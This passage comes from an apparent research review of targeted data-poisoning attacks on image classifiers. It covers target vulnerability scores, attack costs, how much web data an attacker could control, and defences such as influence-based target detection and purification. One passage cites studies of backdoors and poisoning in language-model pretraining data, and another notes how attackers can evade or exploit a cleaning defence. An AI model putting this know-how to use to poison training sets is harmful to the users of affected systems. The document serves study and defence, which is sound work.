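| Gradient matching, one run per class | up to 15 hours | up to 17 years |
| δ, on one clean network | 1.3 seconds | 3.6 hours |
| τ, on one clean network | 30 seconds | 3.5 days |
| EPA, from 100 clean runs | up to a week | up to a week |

The times for δ and τ don't include training the clean network. Xu and colleagues also average δ over eight networks, which raises the time per image to about ten seconds.

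At a 1% budget, an attacker hardly needs help choosing a case. Gradient matching worked in all eight runs in 59% of the plane cases, so an attacker who picked cases at random and tested each one on their own networks would find a reliable one after 1.7 tries on average. That would take less than a day of computing. Calculating EPA first would take longer.

Choosing a good target seems to matter more when the poison budget is smaller. With 50 poisons, gradient matching flipped low-EPA dog images far more often than high-EPA ones.

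Xu and colleagues also argue that the measures help defenders more than they help attackers. This seems doubtful, because an attacker needs only one easy target and can find it with a ranking that is right about a few images. A defender has to protect every image that someone might attack, and each error in the ranking can leave one exposed.

### How much data an attacker can control

The choice of target matters most when poison is scarce, so its importance in practice depends on how much poison a real attacker could plant. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined ten popular datasets and showed how to take over 0.01% of a web-scale dataset. Many of the ten are published as lists of links, partly for legal and privacy reasons, so the content behind a link can change after the list is published. Carlini and colleagues knew of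 no real attack of this kind at the time. They supplied integrity checks that let the most popular download tool detect changed files.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M (some 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images) at about $60.

More recent evidence on what an attacker could reach comes from text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a language model's training data. They worked with stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and put test comments in place of real ones:

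- 3.4% of 181,857 pages had a comment section that they could detect.
- 71.9% of the test comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds. An attacker would therefore have to attempt every page in the archive to control 0.13% of the documents, and a real attacker would reach far fewer pages. Still, 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training set. Success also depends on how the text is placed. The crawler didn't capture text in automated advertisements, so that text never reached the training data.

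These shares are well below the 1% used in most experiments on images. On CIFAR-10, 0.13% would be 65 images and 0.01% would be five. Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching with at least 50 poisoned images, so their tests don't show whether it flips any test images at 0.01%, or whether EPA would predict which ones.

However, a small share of a huge dataset is still a large number of images, and the number may matter more than the share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data. In its account of this research, the AI company Anthropic says it is unrealistic to assume that attackers control a fixed percentage of the training data, because training sets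 grow with the models. If image classifiers behave the same way, 500 poisons is a small number for an attacker who can alter 40,000 images.

That condition may well not hold. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes another attack on language models whose success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. In that attack, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The evidence closest to targeted attacks on images comes from *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons the captions used to train CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Attacks on a single image stopped improving at 35 poisoned samples per target. But the attacker there controls the text, which is a much more direct way to mislabel something than making faint changes to correctly labelled pictures.

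For now, papers should report both the number of poisons and their share of the data. A share of "1%" alone doesn't show whether a real attacker could carry out the attack.

### Reporting success rates

Xu and colleagues propose that evaluators rank test images by EPA and report attack success on the top few per cent, which should be the hardest to flip, instead of averaging over random targets. For planes, this would lower the reported success rate of gradient matching from 79% to about 47%.

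The proposal makes sense for judging an attack, because an attack that flips even the most resistant images probably works on the rest. For a defence, however, the worst case is the images that are easiest to flip. A defence that holds only on images that were already hard to flip has achieved little, but it would look excellent in a test on those images.

Averages can hide this problem. Suppose an attack on 100 targets always flips 60 of them, flips 20 half the time and never flips the other 20, for an average success rate of 70%. One defence halves the success rate on every target, which lowers the average to 35%. A second defence fully protects 70 targets, but the other 30 still flip every time. Its average is 30%, so it looks slightly better. But an attacker who can choose the target is certain to succeed against the second defence and has at most a 50% chance against the first.

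Averages can also hide vulnerable examples in privacy evaluations. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) measured the share of members such an attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members. The share was 4% over the whole population of CIFAR-10 images, but 99.9% for the most vulnerable single image over many training runs. The paper also points out that adding safe examples to the test can by itself improve a defence's average. A test set full of resistant targets would make a poisoning defence look better in the same way.

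Choosing hard targets by EPA is imperfect because some high-EPA images flip nearly every time. The success rate on the top few per cent of images by EPA is therefore an average over a fairly resistant group, not the worst case. To find the worst case, the evaluator has to attack each target several times.

The simplest full report is the distribution of success over targets. Of the 900 plane cases, 528 flipped in all eight runs, 215 in four to seven, and 157 in three or fewer. A reader can work out from these counts how well an attacker who can choose any target would do, and how often an attacker with a fixed target would fail. To test a defence, an evaluator should attack the same targets with and without it to see which ones it protects. Schwarzschild and colleagues provide a fixed list of 100 random cases that would suit this.

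Computing time is the main obstacle to reporting results for each target. Eight runs for each of 100 targets could take 56 days on one GPU when the network trains from scratch. With a frozen network, one attack takes a little over a minute and 100 take about two hours, so evaluators have little reason to report only an average.

Current practice falls short of this. Han and colleagues test each attack at three pixel limits (8, 16 and 22), but with only 20 pairs of images each time. If 17% of cases are resistant, as among the planes, a sample of 20 contains three or four resistant cases on average, but could easily contain one or six. A defence that stopped every attack on 20 random targets could still fail on as many as 14% of all targets (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

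### Ranking images for protection

Xu and colleagues suggest that defenders use the same ranking to choose which test images to protect. A defender would calculate EPA for the test images, or DPS if the true labels are unknown, and give the lowest-scoring images extra protection, such as inspection by a person, a check for disagreement within an ensemble of networks, or a certified defence. Where a particular mistake would be dangerous, the defender would also calculate δ and τ for that wrong label.

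The 2025 version of the paper proposes that defenders recalculate EPA for their most important inputs, such as one person's face in a recognition system, whenever they update the model. If an input had a low EPA or was especially sensitive, they would calculate δ and τ for the labels they were most worried about. A risky combination would trigger an alert, human review of the prediction or an investigation of the training data. The paper doesn't define "low" or "risky" numerically, and experiments with different attacks suggest that no single EPA cutoff would work.

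At a 1% budget, the ranking adds little because most images are vulnerable. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of planes. Suppose that a person checks the model's label for the 50 with the lowest EPA. Gradient matching succeeds on 94% of attempts against these, compared with 79% for ordinary planes. If the attacker picks a plane at random, the review covers:

> 5% × 0.94 / 0.79 ≈ 6% of successful attacks

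Checking 50 planes at random would cover 5% of them. The review would do much better against an attacker who always picks the plane with the lowest EPA, but that attacker could instead pick a plane just past the end of the list. Planes with an EPA of around 0.92 still flipped to "bird" 90% of the time.

The ranking is more useful with less poison. At 0.1%, the low-EPA dogs flipped about two and a half times as often as the high-EPA ones. If other dogs flip at least as often as the high-EPA group, a review list based on EPA would cover at most about two and a half times as many successful attacks as a random list of the same length. That's an improvement, but a short list would still miss most successful attacks.

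Even this depends on EPA predicting attack success on the dataset being used. It barely did so for randomly chosen planes under gradient matching, and on TinyImageNet the later results mostly contradicted the earlier ones. A defender with a new dataset would have to run some attacks to find out whether the ranking is predictive there.

Human review is the most dependable of the suggested protections, since a person who looks at the picture can correct the label whatever caused the error. It also catches the mistakes that networks often make on low-EPA images without any attack. An ensemble is much weaker if its members all train on the same poisoned data. In the 528 plane cases where gradient matching always worked, all eight networks agreed on the wrong label, so a check for disagreement would not have detected any of the attacks. The members need separate training data, as in a partition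 vote. But a partition vote gives its weakest guarantees to images on which its small networks disagree, and these are probably often the low-EPA images that need protection most.

Another problem is that the measures assume a clean model. Xu and colleagues give the defender a clean training set, but a defender who worries about poisoning may not have one. If the data already contain poisons that work, most networks trained on them will consistently give the target the poison class, so the target will have a high DPS and look resistant. Its EPA would still be low, but calculating EPA requires the true label, and a defender who knows that label can see the mistake without any score. It is therefore safest to calculate the ranking on trusted data, before adding anything new.

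A defender can't review or protect an image before knowing that it exists, but can still estimate how easy it would be to flip if it arrives after training. EPA can't be calculated for an unlabelled image. DPS can, if the defender saves the weights from all 4,000 epochs and runs the new image through each version of the model. For a ResNet-18, this takes roughly 180 gigabytes of storage. Calculating δ requires only the final weights, so if those are public, even people outside the company that trained the model could use it to check their own pictures.

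An attacker may also choose a target for its value and accept a lower chance of success. The luggage attacker, for example, cares about one bag, whatever its EPA. Defenders would therefore do better to start with the inputs where a mistake would do serious harm, as the 2025 version suggests, than with those ranked easiest to poison.

For a few such inputs, they could attack their own classifier. Eight runs of gradient matching against one image and one dangerous label take at most 13 hours on one GPU, while EPA can take a week. With a frozen network, the attack takes about a minute. This measures success directly for that image and label, but only for the attack they tried. EPA is faster when there are many inputs to compare.

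Xu and colleagues also suggest that small changes to the test images themselves could make them harder to flip, but they leave this for future work.

### Finding the target after training

A defender who doesn't know which image to protect can look for signs that someone has already attacked one. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) search for test inputs that have an unusually large number of very influential training examples. They do this because a few poisons can change a prediction only if each has a lot of influence on it, while an ordinary prediction usually depends on many training examples with weak influence.

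They estimate influence by comparing gradients at several checkpoints during training:

> influence of example i on the test input = Σₜ ηₜ × cos(angle between gᵢ and g_test at checkpoint t)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, gᵢ is the gradient for the training example, and g_test is the gradient for the test input with the label that the finished model gives it. TracIn does the same but also multiplies by the lengths of the two gradients. Multiplying by the lengths hides poisons, because networks tend to learn them quickly and confidently, which brings their gradients close to zero. Using only the angle between the gradients avoids this problem.

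The search then has three steps:

1. For each test input, measure how far each training example's influence lies above the median, in units of the typical spread.
2. Rank the test inputs by their κ-th highest value. For poisoned images, Hammoudeh and Lowd set κ to 2, so they use the second most influential example.
3. Take the top-ranked input, remove its most influential training examples, retrain, and repeat until the prediction changes.

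They tested this on convex polytope attacks against CIFAR-10 images, with 50 poisons among 25,000 training images and a pretrained network that the victim fine-tuned. The search considered only the 78% of attacks that succeeded. The average of 1/rank for the true target was above 0.8, so the target ranked first in at least 60% of trials. This was their weakest result. They found the targets of a text poisoning attack and two backdoor attacks almost perfectly.

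When the image attack's targets were chosen at random, the cleaning step removed 65% of the poisons and 0.02% of the clean images, without reducing accuracy. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the attack success rate was zero afterwards only because the procedure continues until the prediction changes.

The method is weakest where the target is easiest to flip. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that it may miss an attack that uses fewer than κ poisons, and that this is a risk only when the target is easy enough to flip with so few. Some targets are this easy. Koh and Liang flipped 57% of their test images by altering one training image for each. Lowering κ to 1 would catch such attacks but would probably cause false alarms, since Feldman and Zhang found 774 CIFAR-100 test images that depended heavily on exactly one training image without any attack.

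Easy targets also let attackers use less poison, which generally makes them harder to catch. *Pick your Poison* (2023) proposes the same trade-off for backdoors, where adding more poison makes an attack more reliable but also easier to detect.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested an attacker who knows about the search and designs the poisons to have less measured influence. This lowered the average of 1/rank only from 0.86 to 0.78. The results of the cleaning step for the four class pairs give a hint about easy and hard targets:

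| True class and poison class | Attack success before cleaning | Poisons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Frog to deer | 38% | 18% |
| Dog to bird | 57% | 22% |
| Bird to dog | 76% | 36% |
| Deer to frog | 81% | 85% |

Across the four pairs, the more often the attack succeeded, the more poisons the defender had to remove before the target's label changed. This would make sense if successful attacks on easy targets use more poisons than they need. But four pairs are very few, and the pattern didn't hold in another test, which used 50 poisons from the ordinary attack. In that test, birds flipped more often than dogs (94% against 69%), but the defender had to remove slightly fewer of the poisons.

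An attacker can also exploit the cleaning step to damage the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd used backdoor examples to make a correctly classified image look like a target when it wasn't one. Cleaning the data to change that image's prediction removed 28% to 51% of the clean data and lowered accuracy by 6 to 21 percentage points. Having a person confirm that the prediction is wrong before cleaning starts would prevent this.

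Other methods trace the poisons responsible for a misclassified input after somebody notices the error. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that standard influence functions fail at this in deep networks and offers a modified version. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) finds that Hammoudeh and Lowd's influence estimate works less well when the training data are unbalanced. These methods can help after a failure, but a targeted attack may cause only one wrong prediction, which may go unnoticed.

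### Filtering, purification and augmentation

General defences try to stop the poisons without knowing the target. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) rebuilds every training image from a set of 512 learned codes, which discards the fine pixel changes that poisons depend on. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, it reduced the success of the gradient matching and bullseye polytope attacks to 0% and kept accuracy above 91%. In the same tests, JPEG compression reduced attack success to between 0% and 1.78%. EPIC, a filtering method, left attack success between 10% and 42%, with accuracy as low as 82%.

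A defence that stops every attack protects easy and hard targets equally. Under EPIC, the average attack success rate of 42% could mean that every target is somewhat safer, or that the easiest ones still flip every time. No published test seems to compare these defences on easy and hard targets separately, although anyone with the results for each target could do so without running more attacks.

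Filters may not protect all test images equally. The deep k-NN defence removes training images whose nearest neighbours in feature space have a different label. Against convex polytope attacks, it discards 4.3% of the clean data on average, compared with at most 0.03% for Hammoudeh and Lowd's cleaning step. Among clean images, it is most likely to discard those that look unlike their class. Feldman and Zhang found that some test images depend on such training images. A filter could therefore make typical test images safer while leaving unusual ones with fewer of the training images they depend on.

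Stronger data augmentation may also help the resistant images most. In Wang and colleagues' partition votes on CIFAR-10, it roughly doubled the number of changes the vote could withstand. If each image's votes keep the same proportions, an image with a radius of 20 gains about 20, while one with a radius of 1 gains only one or two.
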